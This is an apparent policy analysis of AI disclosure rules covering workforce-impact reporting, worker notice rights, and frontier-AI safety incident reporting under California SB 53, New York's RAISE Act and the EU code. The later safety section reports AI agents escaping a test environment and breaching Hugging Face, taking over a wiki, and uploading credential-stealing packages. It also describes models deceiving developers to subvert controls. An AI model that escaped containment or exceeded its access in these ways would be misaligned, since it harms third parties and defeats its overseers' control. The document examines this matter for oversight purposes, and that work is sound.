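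A change in who takes part could also look like a change in AI use. If the suppliers that submit data in the first year handle 60% of the country's AI requests and the rest join in the second, the database total would rise by two-thirds even if AI use stayed the same. Readers couldn't subtract the newcomers' requests, because the bill forbids attributing data to any participant. The department could avoid the problem by also publishing growth for the suppliers that took part in both years, as long as there were enough of them to hide each one's figures.

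### What suppliers can't see

Suppliers know what customers ask their models to do, but not what happens to the customers' staff. A sixfold rise in the insurer's requests would look the same in the usage record whether the insurer had laid off 50 people, absorbed a surge in claims without hiring, or started checking every claim twice.

The data would omit some of the most consequential systems. S. 4476 excludes systems that a company designs mainly for its own use and systems built for one narrow technical function. If the insurer built its own claims model, the data would include 900 employees using a chatbot to tidy up emails but not the model that settles 60% of its claims. A firm that runs a downloadable model on its own computers also leaves no usage record with a supplier.

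The bill also bars participants from submitting anything their contracts with customers forbid them to disclose. Large firms are the most likely to negotiate such contracts, and they employ most of the workers at firms that use AI. The data would therefore probably cover individuals and small businesses better than banks and insurers.

AI companies already publish some usage data, but it has the same gap. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a working paper by OpenAI staff and academic economists, found that by June 2025 about 73% of messages were unrelated to work. The study covered consumer accounts and excluded the business versions of ChatGPT. Anthropic's Economic Index, which sorts conversations with its Claude models by O*NET task, has also covered business customers. Its September 2025 edition found that in 77% of the business use it sampled, customers handed tasks to the model rather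 than working through them with it. Both figures are over a year old and will have changed since. Neither company could tell whether the tasks people gave its model had previously been anyone's job.

### Filings, surveys and logs

| | Mandatory firm reports | Official sample surveys | Provider-side data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every firm above the threshold that files | Firms of all sizes, but few in any one town and industry | Customers of suppliers that take part, without in-house or narrow systems |
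| Accuracy | Good for headcounts, poor for causes | Same difficulty with causes, but a known margin of error | Very good for the amount and kind of use, nothing on jobs |
| Delay | Two to five months under S. 3108, up to eighteen in New York | Usually weeks for the Census Bureau's business survey | At least 91 days under S. 4476 |
| Main bias | Firms play down what could embarrass them | Some firms don't reply | Suppliers choose whether to take part |

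A compulsory report from every firm can be less accurate than a random sample. Suppose 50,000 firms must file, and 5,000 of them, or 10%, have cut jobs because of AI. If half of those firms file and 90% of the others do, the labor department would receive 43,000 reports, 2,500 of them mentioning AI cuts, and publish a figure of 5.8%. A random sample of 2,000 firms that all answered honestly would give 10%, plus or minus 1.3 points. Real surveys are less accurate than that because many firms ignore them, but a firm that trusts a promise of confidentiality has less reason to hide its answer.

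The sample would be too small for the training official, though. It would include one firm in 25, so if Syracuse had 75 banks and insurers, about three would be in it. For a local budget, filings from nearly all firms are better than a sample, provided the missing firms aren't concentrated in one place.

S. 3108 would let the Labor Secretary put its questions into an existing confidential survey. Firms would then probably answer more frankly and have one less form to fill in, but no inspector, investor or union could look up a company's answers. Officials would have to choose between frank answers and scrutiny of individual companies, because a firm that knows an inspector will read its answers will write them with the inspector in mind. According to The Conference Board, another bipartisan bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act (S. 3339), would also add AI questions to official surveys, and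 would require employers to state in their WARN notices when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff.

The most useful part of S. 4476 for statisticians may be a clause that would set up a working group to improve public labor-market data that combine age with occupation. The clause doesn't involve AI companies, but the improved data might show that employers had stopped hiring 23-year-olds as claims clerks, even if no employer had laid anyone off.

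### Pay data nobody was ready for

The American government has already tried adding sensitive questions to a compulsory employer form. Since 1966, private employers with at least 100 staff have had to file the EEO-1, which breaks down their workforce by sex, race and job category. In 2016 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which collects the form and enforces the laws against job discrimination, added questions about pay and hours. The White House budget office stopped the pay collection in 2017 because of the burden on employers, but a women's rights group sued and a court ordered it to go ahead. The EEOC collected pay data for 2017 and 2018, covering about 70,000 employers a year, and then dropped the questions.

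The National Academies' *Evaluation of Compensation Data Collected Through the EEO-1 Form* (2023) traced the biggest gap to the EEOC's own list of employers, which was so incomplete that the agency asked only 65% of eligible firms to report. Nearly all of those did. Firms could also leave out pay at sites with fewer than 50 employees, so the EEOC received pay data for only 55% of eligible workplaces. For its own test analyses, the panel set aside 35% of that data as possibly unreliable, which would leave data for about 36% of eligible workplaces.

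Some errors were enormous. One employer reported more than 250 million employees, when the largest in the country has about 1.4 million. A simple check at submission would have caught this. Workplaces also got new identification numbers every year, which made it hard to track one from 2017 to 2018. The same practice in AI reports would seriously weaken the comparison between insurers with and without claims models, which depends on tracking each insurer over several years.

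The form had employers sort pay into 12 bands, which were often too wide to show a gap. In Silicon Valley technology firms, most or all executives fell into the top band, so a woman on $300,000 and a man on $3 million would look equally paid. The panel pointed out that other federal agencies collect exact pay for individual workers, with less effort for employers. Regulators designing an AI form face the same choice between exact figures and broad categories. An insurer can export "264,000 of 440,000 claims" from its claims system, but it has to work out whether that makes its use of AI "moderate" or "extensive".

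After cleaning, the data gave national pay gaps similar to those from surveys of individuals, so they added little to national estimates. Their advantage was in showing how pay differed within and between particular employers, which no other federal source did. The panel thought investigators could use the data to decide which complaints to look at first, but not to conclude that an employer had discriminated. The collection was rushed under a court order, and a planned one would presumably have gone better.

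The EEOC made little visible use of the pay data. It had decided by 2020 that their "practical utility" didn't justify the burden, before the National Academies had studied them. In March 2024 it put national figures on a public dashboard, more than five years after the last period they covered.

The older questions about headcount have been more useful. Olson and Savage report that the EEOC has used them to set priorities and to judge whether one complaint might be part of a wider pattern. Kalpana Kotagal, the commission's only Democrat, gave the example of Vallarta, a California supermarket chain that the EEOC accuses of failing to recruit, hire or promote people who weren't Hispanic. Its EEO-1 forms showed that nearly all its employees were Hispanic. That gave investigators a reason to ask for more information, though it didn't settle the case, since the chain's applicants may also be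 mostly Hispanic.

Even that use may end, because in July 2026 the commission voted 2–1 to propose abolishing the EEO-1 and related reports. The majority argued that the forms may encourage employers to discriminate in order to balance their numbers, that collecting racial data from everyone may be unconstitutional, and that investigators can ask an employer for records once there is a complaint. The EEOC estimated that running the EEO-1 costs it about $3.9 million a year. Former Democratic commissioners replied that there is little evidence of employers using the data for quotas. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no final rule.

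The constitutional argument wouldn't apply to an AI form that didn't ask about race. The argument in favor of waiting for a complaint would still apply, but it is weakest where the people affected can't tell that anything happened. A shop worker may notice who gets promoted, but a rejected job applicant can't tell from the email that a model ranked them 400th.

The episode also shows how easily a collection can lapse. The EEOC gathered the headcount data for 2024 but hadn't published them by July 2026. It also removed from its website a 2024 report that found women had made almost no gains in technology jobs between 2014 and 2022. An AI report needs perhaps five or ten years of consistent data to show a trend, and a new administration can end it at any point.

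### China's algorithm filings

Since March 2022, China has required companies to file reports on recommendation algorithms that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Companies file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launching the service. The rules cover algorithms that rank news, suggest videos and assign work, such as a courier's next delivery. Each company submits the algorithm's type and purpose and its own assessment of the risks. The regulator publishes a much shorter version. Its first list, published in August 2022, had 30 entries from companies including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Later rules extended the duty to services that generate text and images.

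The public list shows that a company uses an algorithm to assign deliveries and roughly what information goes into it, but not how many minutes it allows a courier, which is what couriers complain about. The regulator should know more from the private part of the filing, and it can act on that information. In late 2024, it and three other agencies ran a campaign against algorithms that trap users in narrow content, overcharge loyal customers or push couriers too hard. Outsiders can't tell whether officials used the filings to decide where to look or were responding to years of press coverage.

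Chinese companies also have a stronger reason to file carefully than American ones would. The regulator can cause problems for a service if it dislikes the paperwork, so companies know that someone may read what they file. New York's labor department would have no such power over a bank's software, and few Americans would want to give it a power that China also uses to control what people read.

### Europe's database of high-risk systems

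The EU's AI Act will create a database of AI systems used for sensitive purposes, such as choosing job candidates or judging whether someone can repay a loan. Article 49 of the Act requires the provider, the company that puts a system on the market, to register it beforehand. Public authorities must also register their use of such systems, but most private employers don't have to. The database would therefore list a hiring tool once, however many customers it had.

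The part most relevant to regulators concerns companies that exempt themselves. A provider that decides its system falls in a sensitive area but poses no significant risk, for example because it only sorts applications by date, must still register the system and keep a written assessment that authorities can request. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping this registration duty to save companies money, but the attempt failed, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The final law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), calls these entries crucial for "market surveillance and public accountability" and only reduces the information companies must enter.

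New York City's hiring law lacks such a rule, so researchers couldn't tell an exempt employer from one breaking the law. In Europe, an official could list every hiring tool whose provider claims an exemption, request twenty of the assessments and check how many are justified. A provider could still avoid the list by deciding that its product isn't AI or isn't for hiring, but it would then have no registered assessment to cite if challenged.

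Nobody has been able to test this yet. The same amendments postponed the rules for systems in these sensitive areas from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products to August 2028, so the database probably won't fill up until the rules apply. The public also won't see all of it. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that providers of systems for law enforcement, migration and border control must register even their real-world tests in a closed section.

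A labor inspector who wanted to know which employers use a particular hiring tool would find only the vendor in the database. The inspector would have to ask the vendor for a customer list, which would still be quicker than writing to every employer in the country.

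## What workers could do with the reports

Claims staff at an insurer can't ask a software vendor who its customers are, as a labor inspector can. Their own questions are whether their jobs will last the year and whether they can still do anything about it. Information could reach them in three ways: the state could publish totals, the employer could write to the people affected, or the employer could be required to explain a system to workers' representatives before switching it on.

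| What workers get | What they could do with it | When it would have to arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Statewide totals | Choose a trade to train for, or campaign for a law or a training budget | Before the course or the budget year starts |
| A notice to the people affected | Look for work, retrain, or contest a decision | Weeks before the last day, or while an appeal is still possible |
| An explanation to their representatives | Bargain over staffing, pay and how the system treats people | Before the employer commits to the system |

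New York's bill would give workers only totals. An adjuster who lost a job in January 2027 would have to wait until June 2028 to see the total that includes that loss, and by then would probably have found other work or stopped looking. The total would also come too late for a rejected applicant, who has 180 or 300 days, depending on the state, to file a federal discrimination charge.

Totals would be more useful to people who are still choosing a career. A 19-year-old deciding whether to train as a claims adjuster could use an eighteen-month-old figure, but New York's report would break the data down by sector, location and firm size, not by occupation. Unions would mostly use the totals in politics, and without employers' names they couldn't press a particular firm, as they can when employers publish their pay gaps.

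### California's layoff notice

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 951 on 30 September 2026. The law adds questions about AI to the written notice that employers already had to give 60 days before a mass layoff, a closure or a move of at least 100 miles (CalMatters, *SB 951*, 2026). The notice goes to the workers, the state's Employment Development Department, the local workforce board and elected local leaders.

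The duty applies at sites that have employed at least 75 people in the past year. Employers must answer the new questions when AI "or other automated technology" that replaces or automates positions causes the event "in whole or in substantial part". Unlike S. 3108, the law would therefore cover an employer that replaced fifty clerks with a script that follows fixed rules.

The employer must write "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top of the notice. It must also give the number, occupations and work locations of the workers whose layoffs are substantially due to the technology, list the job functions the technology will take over, and name the type of system.

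Suppose the insurer with the claims model is in California and dismisses its 50 claims staff within 30 days. It might state in its notice that a claims-decision model will assess routine claims. An adjuster could reasonably conclude that disputed claims are a safer specialism and apply for jobs handling them. If the notice came on 1 March, the adjuster would have until 30 April to apply, or to start a course, while still on the payroll. A training official could also use the notice, because it gives the occupations and places that S. 3108 leaves out.

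The department must publish a summary of these notices and post a statewide summary every quarter. It already updates its list of layoff notices twice a week. Money Tracker Daily's *California Layoffs (WARN Notices)* (2026) counted 622 notices covering 32,963 workers from July to November 2026. If automation had caused 5% of these layoffs, the new summaries would have covered about 31 notices and 1,650 workers. If the summaries name employers, as the existing list does, a union at a rival insurer could read them before its own contract talks.

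Giella says this starts in July 2027, but the law's text sets no date. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that California laws generally take effect the following 1 January unless they specify otherwise. It gives July 2027 for a companion law, SB 947. So employers will probably face the new questions from 1 January 2027.

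The law does not cover many job cuts. An insurer that dismissed 49 people, or 25 in March and 25 in May, would not have to give notice, nor would a hospital that replaced twelve nurses. The 60 posts that the insurer leaves unfilled would not appear in a notice either. A company that moves a call centre abroad must give notice even if only a small share of its workforce is affected, but a company that keeps the centre open and replaces 40 of its staff with a chatbot does not have to.

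Earlier drafts went much further. The first would have required 90 days' notice of layoffs affecting 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less. The version that lawmakers considered in July, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026), would have given displaced workers at employers with more than 100 staff a right of first bid on other positions there. It would also have required employers to name the company that built or sold the system, and to tell the state when automation led them to stop hiring for an occupation permanently.

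All of those provisions have been removed. In place of the hiring notice, the department must send the legislature a report on AI and hiring by 1 January 2028. The report has to include only one of four listed items, and a summary of existing research would be enough. Losing the right to bid probably matters most to the workers. The 50 adjusters would still learn why they are losing their jobs, but they would have no right to bid for the 10 jobs looking after the model.

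Enforcement is stronger than for New York's empty checkbox, at least on paper. Workers, their representatives and local governments can sue an employer that fails to give notice, for up to 60 days' back pay, and the employer also risks a fine of up to $500 a day. SB 951 leaves these penalties unchanged, according to Littler. They were written for employers that give no notice, so a court may have to decide whether they also apply to one that gives 60 days' notice but leaves out AI. Workers would at least see what their employer had written and could contradict it.

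### When software judges the worker

SB 947 covers software used to evaluate workers rather than replace them. From July 2027, California employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision with other evidence, such as peer reviews or personnel files. According to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), the employer must also give the worker a written notice that says AI was primarily used, describes the employee data behind the decision and names someone who can explain it.

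*On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the healthcare company Kaiser Permanente and whose hoarse voice has caused her trouble with software that scores her empathy. If an employer disciplined someone in her position mainly because of a low score, the worker might blame a hostile supervisor. A notice that the score was used would let them point out that the software had marked them down for a hoarse voice.

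The word "primarily" is the weak point. An employer that gave the score slightly less weight than a supervisor's opinion could argue that it owed no notice, much as employers can avoid New York City's hiring-algorithm law. The notice also comes after the employer has decided.

From October 2027, Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 will require employers that use automated technology in hiring, promotion, discipline and similar decisions to give written notice beforehand, according to Boudjalis in *Connecticut's New AI Law*. An applicant with a speech impairment could then tell the employer about it before a video interview. Employers also have a reason to test the software for bias. National Law Review reports that a court may consider such testing in a discrimination case, although employers can't defend themselves by pointing to the software.

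Connecticut's layoff rule started sooner, on 1 October 2026, and it does much less for workers. An employer filing a federal layoff notice must also say whether the job cuts are "related to" its use of AI or to another new technology, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. The answer goes to the state labor department, and the employer doesn't have to say which jobs or functions the technology took over. "Related to" is a broader test than California's "substantial part", but the employer can answer with one word, as in New York.

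The federal notice requirement also has higher thresholds than California's. It applies to employers with at least 100 full-time staff, and a layoff of 50 to 499 people counts only if they make up at least a third of the site's workforce. The insurer would therefore not have to answer the question for its 50 layoffs, and it would not have to in New York either.

Since 1 January 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has required employers to tell employees when they use AI in recruitment, promotion, discipline, dismissal and several other employment decisions. It also bars employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. The act leaves the timing and form of the notice to the state's human rights department. A worker who knows only that the company "uses AI in promotions" can't tell whether it affected their own case, but has a reason to ask, and can file a complaint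 with the department if the answer suggests discrimination.

### Asking questions before the system arrives

A worker who receives a notice can contest one decision, but elected representatives who know the rule behind it could get that rule changed. In 2021 Spain gave representatives a right to this information through a decree that was mainly about food-delivery couriers but also amended the general labour code. Every employer must tell its works council, the elected body that represents staff, about the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms or AI systems that affect decisions on working conditions, hiring or keeping a job.

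A delivery firm might rank couriers for weekend shifts by giving 50% of the weight to availability, 30% to speed and 20% to attendance. Suppose two couriers each score 90 for availability and 80 for speed. One has perfect attendance and scores 89 overall. The other was ill for two weeks, gets 50 for attendance and scores 79. If weekend shifts go to couriers who score above 80, the second courier loses them because of the illness. Neither courier could work this out from their own shifts, but a works council that knew the weights could do so in minutes and ask the firm to stop counting sick leave.

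The Spanish right doesn't require the firm to hand over its code or get the council's agreement. The law entitles the council to the information as often as is appropriate but sets no deadline, so a council may learn the weights months after the firm has started using them.

The EU's AI Act specifies when employers must disclose but requires them to disclose less. Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must tell workers' representatives and the affected staff that the staff will be subject to it, but need not disclose its parameters. High-risk systems include software that screens applicants, evaluates performance or allocates tasks based on people's behaviour. The EU has postponed the rules that contain this duty to 2 December 2027.

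None of this would do much for the 400 people in the claims department. The model that replaces them makes decisions about customers' claims, not about staff, so the AI Act's workplace duty doesn't apply, and Spain's probably doesn't either. A 2002 EU directive is more help because it requires larger employers to inform and consult staff representatives on decisions likely to lead to substantial changes in work organisation, whether or not AI is involved. For job losses, a general right to be consulted may help workers more than rules on algorithms.

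American unions have similar rights where an employer recognises them, though most American workers have no union. The employer generally has to bargain over the effects of layoffs and give the union the information it needs to do so, but the union has to know what to ask for. A notice that named the functions a model would take over could prompt the union to ask for the insurer's staffing plan and bargain for retraining before the 60 days ran out.

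The EU's Platform Work Directive gives the most detailed rights, to people who work through apps such as ride-hailing services. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Platforms must disclose what their systems monitor, which decisions the systems make or support, and the main parameters and their weights. Workers' representatives must get this information before the platform uses the system. They can bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay reasonable costs. A worker can also demand a written explanation when the platform suspends an account or refuses payment, and ask for a person to review the decision. The directive doesn't cover a warehouse that uses the same kind of software to manage its own employees.

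### Whether workers have used such rights

Spain has had its rule the longest, but there is little good evidence on how often works councils have used it. The best-known case is the delivery company Just Eat, which signed a collective agreement with Spain's two largest unions in December 2021. The agreement included information on the algorithms that organise couriers' work and a joint committee to discuss them. This shows that a union can turn the right into a lasting arrangement. But Just Eat was already willing to employ its couriers and negotiate a whole contract with them, so the case is weak evidence of what a council can get from a company that resists.

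Glovo, a larger rival, kept treating most of its Spanish couriers as self-employed after the 2021 decree, and announced only in December 2024 that it would employ them. Self-employed couriers don't elect a works council, so for three years the right was of little use to many of the couriers who had inspired it. Spanish banks are a more typical case. Their 2021 collective agreement requires them to tell unions about AI in personnel decisions only where no human is involved. That duty is narrower than the law's, and a bank whose managers click "approve" on each decision could say it had nothing to report.

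Individuals have also used information rights to contest decisions. Drivers for Uber and Ola, backed by a British drivers' union, sued in the Netherlands under EU data protection law after the companies deactivated accounts or withheld details of how they managed drivers. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely sided with the drivers. It found that the human involvement Uber relied on in several deactivations was little more than symbolic. The case took about two and a half years and required a union willing to pay lawyers, which few dismissed workers could manage alone.

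These cases suggest that a right to information gets used when workers have an organisation that can exercise it. They don't show how much such a right improves working conditions in general, and it is too early to judge the effect of the Platform Work Directive.

### The unions' case and the employers' case

The California unions that sponsored SB 951 argued that policymakers needed "reliable, local data" to respond to AI and support the workers it affects first. Their coalition told the committee that the state could combine the notices with research and developers' own data. In a press release from the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) after the signing, union president Lorena Gonzalez described the wider package as the beginning of guardrails to "ensure human control over this technology".

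An employer could reply that the workers would have had 60 days' notice anyway. They need a new job whether they lost the old one to a model or to a recession, and the law no longer gives them first claim on other openings. That is a serious objection to the line at the top of the notice, which changes nothing a worker can do, but it is less persuasive about the list of functions. A clerk whose employer is moving to Nevada can look for the same job across town, but if a model has taken over the clerk's work, the employer across town may be buying the model too.

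The unions' evidence is also weak because their letter relied on counts of announced job cuts, which include cuts that companies blamed on AI but would have made anyway. The unions could answer that this is why they want a legal notice to replace the press releases, but a notice would be better only if employers filled it in honestly.

One of the business groups' objections led to a change. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which represents technology companies, objected that a draft applied only to layoffs "caused in whole" by AI, which it called "nearly impossible to establish". It cited more than 160 New York notices, none of which attributed the layoffs solely to AI. The committee agreed that hardly any layoff has a single cause and widened the test to "substantial part". But New York's form never asked whether AI was the sole cause, so the absence of such notices may reflect employers'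 reluctance to blame AI as much as the difficulty of identifying the cause.

The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill was premature because Newsom had already ordered a review. In an executive order of 21 May 2026, he asked officials to recommend changes to the layoff-notice law and to launch, within 90 days, a dashboard of AI's effects on employment based on unemployment insurance data. This is a good argument against collecting totals from employers, since the state may be able to estimate them from records it already has. But it doesn't apply to the notice to workers, because an adjuster can't learn from a dashboard which parts of the job the insurer is automating.

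The Leadership Group's best point was that the draft put duties on AI layoffs that didn't exist for "economically driven layoffs of the same size". The committee partly addressed this by folding the bill into the existing notice and dropping some of the extra duties. The remaining imbalance could make the data less reliable. An insurer that blames falling sales files an ordinary notice, while one that blames the claims model has to answer more questions and make an embarrassing admission at the top of the page. When a layoff has several causes, many employers would blame sales.

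California could remove that temptation by asking every employer that files a layoff notice, whatever the reason, which of the workers' tasks software will do after they leave. The insurer would list routine claims, and a restaurant closing for lack of customers would write "none". The adjusters would learn what they needed to know without anyone having to agree on why they lost their jobs.

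## What safety oversight needs to know about AI deployment

A list of the tasks that software will take over would be much less useful to someone at, say, an emergency agency or a hospital regulator who is watching for serious accidents or loss of control. They would care less about how many people a system had replaced than about what it could do if it went wrong. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they can't readily stop it.

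### What a safety official would ask

An official would probably start by asking which systems can act without a person's approval and what they can reach. Suppose an insurer's claims model pays claims of up to $5,000 without review. If it can only send money to the account on file, a fault would cost the insurer money until somebody noticed. If it can also change account details and write to customers, the same fault could do damage that is much harder to undo. The insurer could describe the purpose of either version as "handling claims".

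The official would also want to know how many critical services rely on the same model. Suppose a region's 20 hospitals buy triage software from five vendors, the largest of which supplies six hospitals. If four of the vendors, which together supply 17 hospitals, built their products on the same language model, one faulty update to that model could affect all 17. An official who knew only which vendor each hospital used would expect a single failure to affect at most six. A hospital may not know which model its vendor uses, so the vendor would have to answer this question on the form.

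Reports of past accidents would also help, including those that did no harm, because an agent that mistakenly deletes a test database might have access to the real one next time.

An official would ask the companies that build AI how much of their research AI now does. If models design and run most of a company's experiments, the company may improve its models faster, with fewer people able to notice mistakes. Kwon and Casper (2026) add in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that developers often run their own models with fewer safeguards and wider access than customers get. Outsiders see far less of this internal deployment because it produces no customer complaints or product reviews.

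The two job-impact bills would collect almost none of this.

| What a safety official would want to know | S. 3108 | New York's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems act without approval | No item | Partly, through "any human oversight" |
| What those systems can reach | No item | Only whether they handle sensitive personal data |
| Which critical services share a model | No item | No item |
| What has gone wrong | No item | No item, though firms would list their risk-reduction measures |
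| How much AI research AI does | No item | Only objectives, and frequency and length of use |

New York's labor department could add questions, but the New York State Assembly limited them to the "hiring and business impacts" of AI, so the department might not be able to ask about an accident that caused no job or financial losses. Its published totals by sector, place and firm size also wouldn't show that 17 hospitals shared a model. These omissions are reasonable in bills about jobs. Three other sets of rules are meant to deal with serious harm from AI, but they cover developers rather than the firms that use their products.

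### California's threshold

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

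A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger. The law defines four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
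- A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

California's law had its first big test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubted that the law required a report. Nobody was hurt, which ruled out three of its four categories of reportable incident. The fourth would have required OpenAI to conclude that its agents had been deceptive and that the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and a developer could honestly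 dispute both.

State officials agreed. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. On the same reading, a foreign government could steal a developer's most capable unreleased model and the developer would not have to report the theft to California unless somebody died or was injured.

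The case for a high reporting threshold justifies excluding trivial faults, but not setting the threshold so high that the public would usually have heard about a reportable event already. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure and incident reporting leave developers room to experiment, because the state builds its rules around demonstrated risks. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that lawmakers hadn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Nobody would benefit if the office received a report each time an engineer's coding assistant crashed.

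When an incident qualifies, the report must include only the date, the reason it qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether it involved internal use. According to Arnold and Llerena, officials would still have to find out how long OpenAI took to notice the Hugging Face breach, whether there had been earlier warnings, how quickly the company told those affected, and when it planned to use the model again.

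### The summaries nobody outside can read

SB 53's second duty applies even if no one has been hurt. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the emergency office a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. No other American rule now in force comes as close to requiring companies to report on internal deployment.

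The word "any" weakens the requirement, because a developer must summarise only the assessments it carries out in a quarter. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that a company can therefore limit what the state learns by assessing its risks less thoroughly. It couldn't easily skip assessments altogether, since it must publish a framework explaining how it manages internal risks and must follow that framework, but it writes the framework itself. Kwon and Casper note that the state receives summaries without the underlying test results and has no independent way to verify them.

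The summaries are confidential, and the law doesn't authorise the emergency office to share them, even with federal agencies. Outsiders can't tell how many the office has received. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Outsiders have learned more from the parts of SB 53 that require publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which alleges that OpenAI released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including for loss of control. OpenAI may have an answer to this. The Midas Project could make the complaint only because it could compare a public commitment with a public record, which nobody outside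 the emergency office can do with a confidential summary.

### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it produced no filings in 2026. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. But New York and Illinois both adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, so New York will get earlier reports of the same few events. A more promising difference is New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write detailed rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that a developer "may" amend its report if it learns more. Since a company may know very little when the first report is due, the new office would do well to require amendments.

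The EU asks for much more. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents. Most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply. According to the law firm BCLP, signatories also send a report on a model's risks to the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces these rules, before putting the model on the market.

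| Rule | Incidents that count | Deadline | What the report must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, and some cases of deception by a model | 15 days | Date, reason it qualifies, short description, whether internal use was involved |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same definition | 72 hours | Little more than a date and a summary |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Timeline, harm, people affected, chain of events, the model's role, root cause, corrective steps |

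Under the European code, developers must also send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group. An official who received all this could answer most of the questions Arnold and Llerena raise.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, but the Institute for Law & AI doubts that the wording of the EU AI Act required it to. The Act's definition of a serious incident refers to harm to "property", which seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind the courts. The Act also applies mainly to models on the European market, and OpenAI said it had never intended to release the model chiefly responsible. The involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the episode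 was under way, provides a better legal basis for the report. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI might not have had to report the breach.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers AI systems that are not on the market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes a test and affects real systems. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, argues that the Act can also cover a system that a developer uses only internally.

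### What the European filings revealed

The known record of OpenAI's reports to the AI Office is patchy:

- OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach.
- It reported that its agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki, where they made roughly 18,000 posts in two months.
- It did not report an incident in May 2026, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of uploads, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.
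- It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

The wiki case shows how little the public learns from a filing. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that a report had arrived and said such reports were "not just a tick-box", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. But he wouldn't say when OpenAI had sent it. The Act requires a report "without undue delay", so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI complied without knowing the date. The incident itself came to light through outside researchers rather than the reporting rules.

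Officials presumably learned more than the public did. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine a company for incomplete answers. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) reports that the office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", which are private. The office was adding 38 staff, according to Fortune (2026), so there is a good chance that an expert will read a filing.

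Most of what the public knows about the year's incidents came from voluntary statements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, from journalists, and from investigators whom OpenAI chose to admit. Mission Local reports that OpenAI restricted two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May, and that the groups agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

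Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. A company might reasonably want this because being candid puts it at a disadvantage when its rivals can stay silent. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that voluntary reporting brings more scrutiny to the companies that cooperate. Governor Newsom has also ordered officials to recommend a wider definition of a reportable incident.

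### Automated-vehicle crashes

The closest test of mandatory incident reports for AI is the *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued in 2021. It covers vehicles with automated driving systems, which are meant to drive without help in certain conditions, and vehicles with driver assistance, which steer and control their speed but require a person to keep watching the road. Named manufacturers and operators must report crashes above a set severity if the system was in use within 30 seconds of impact.

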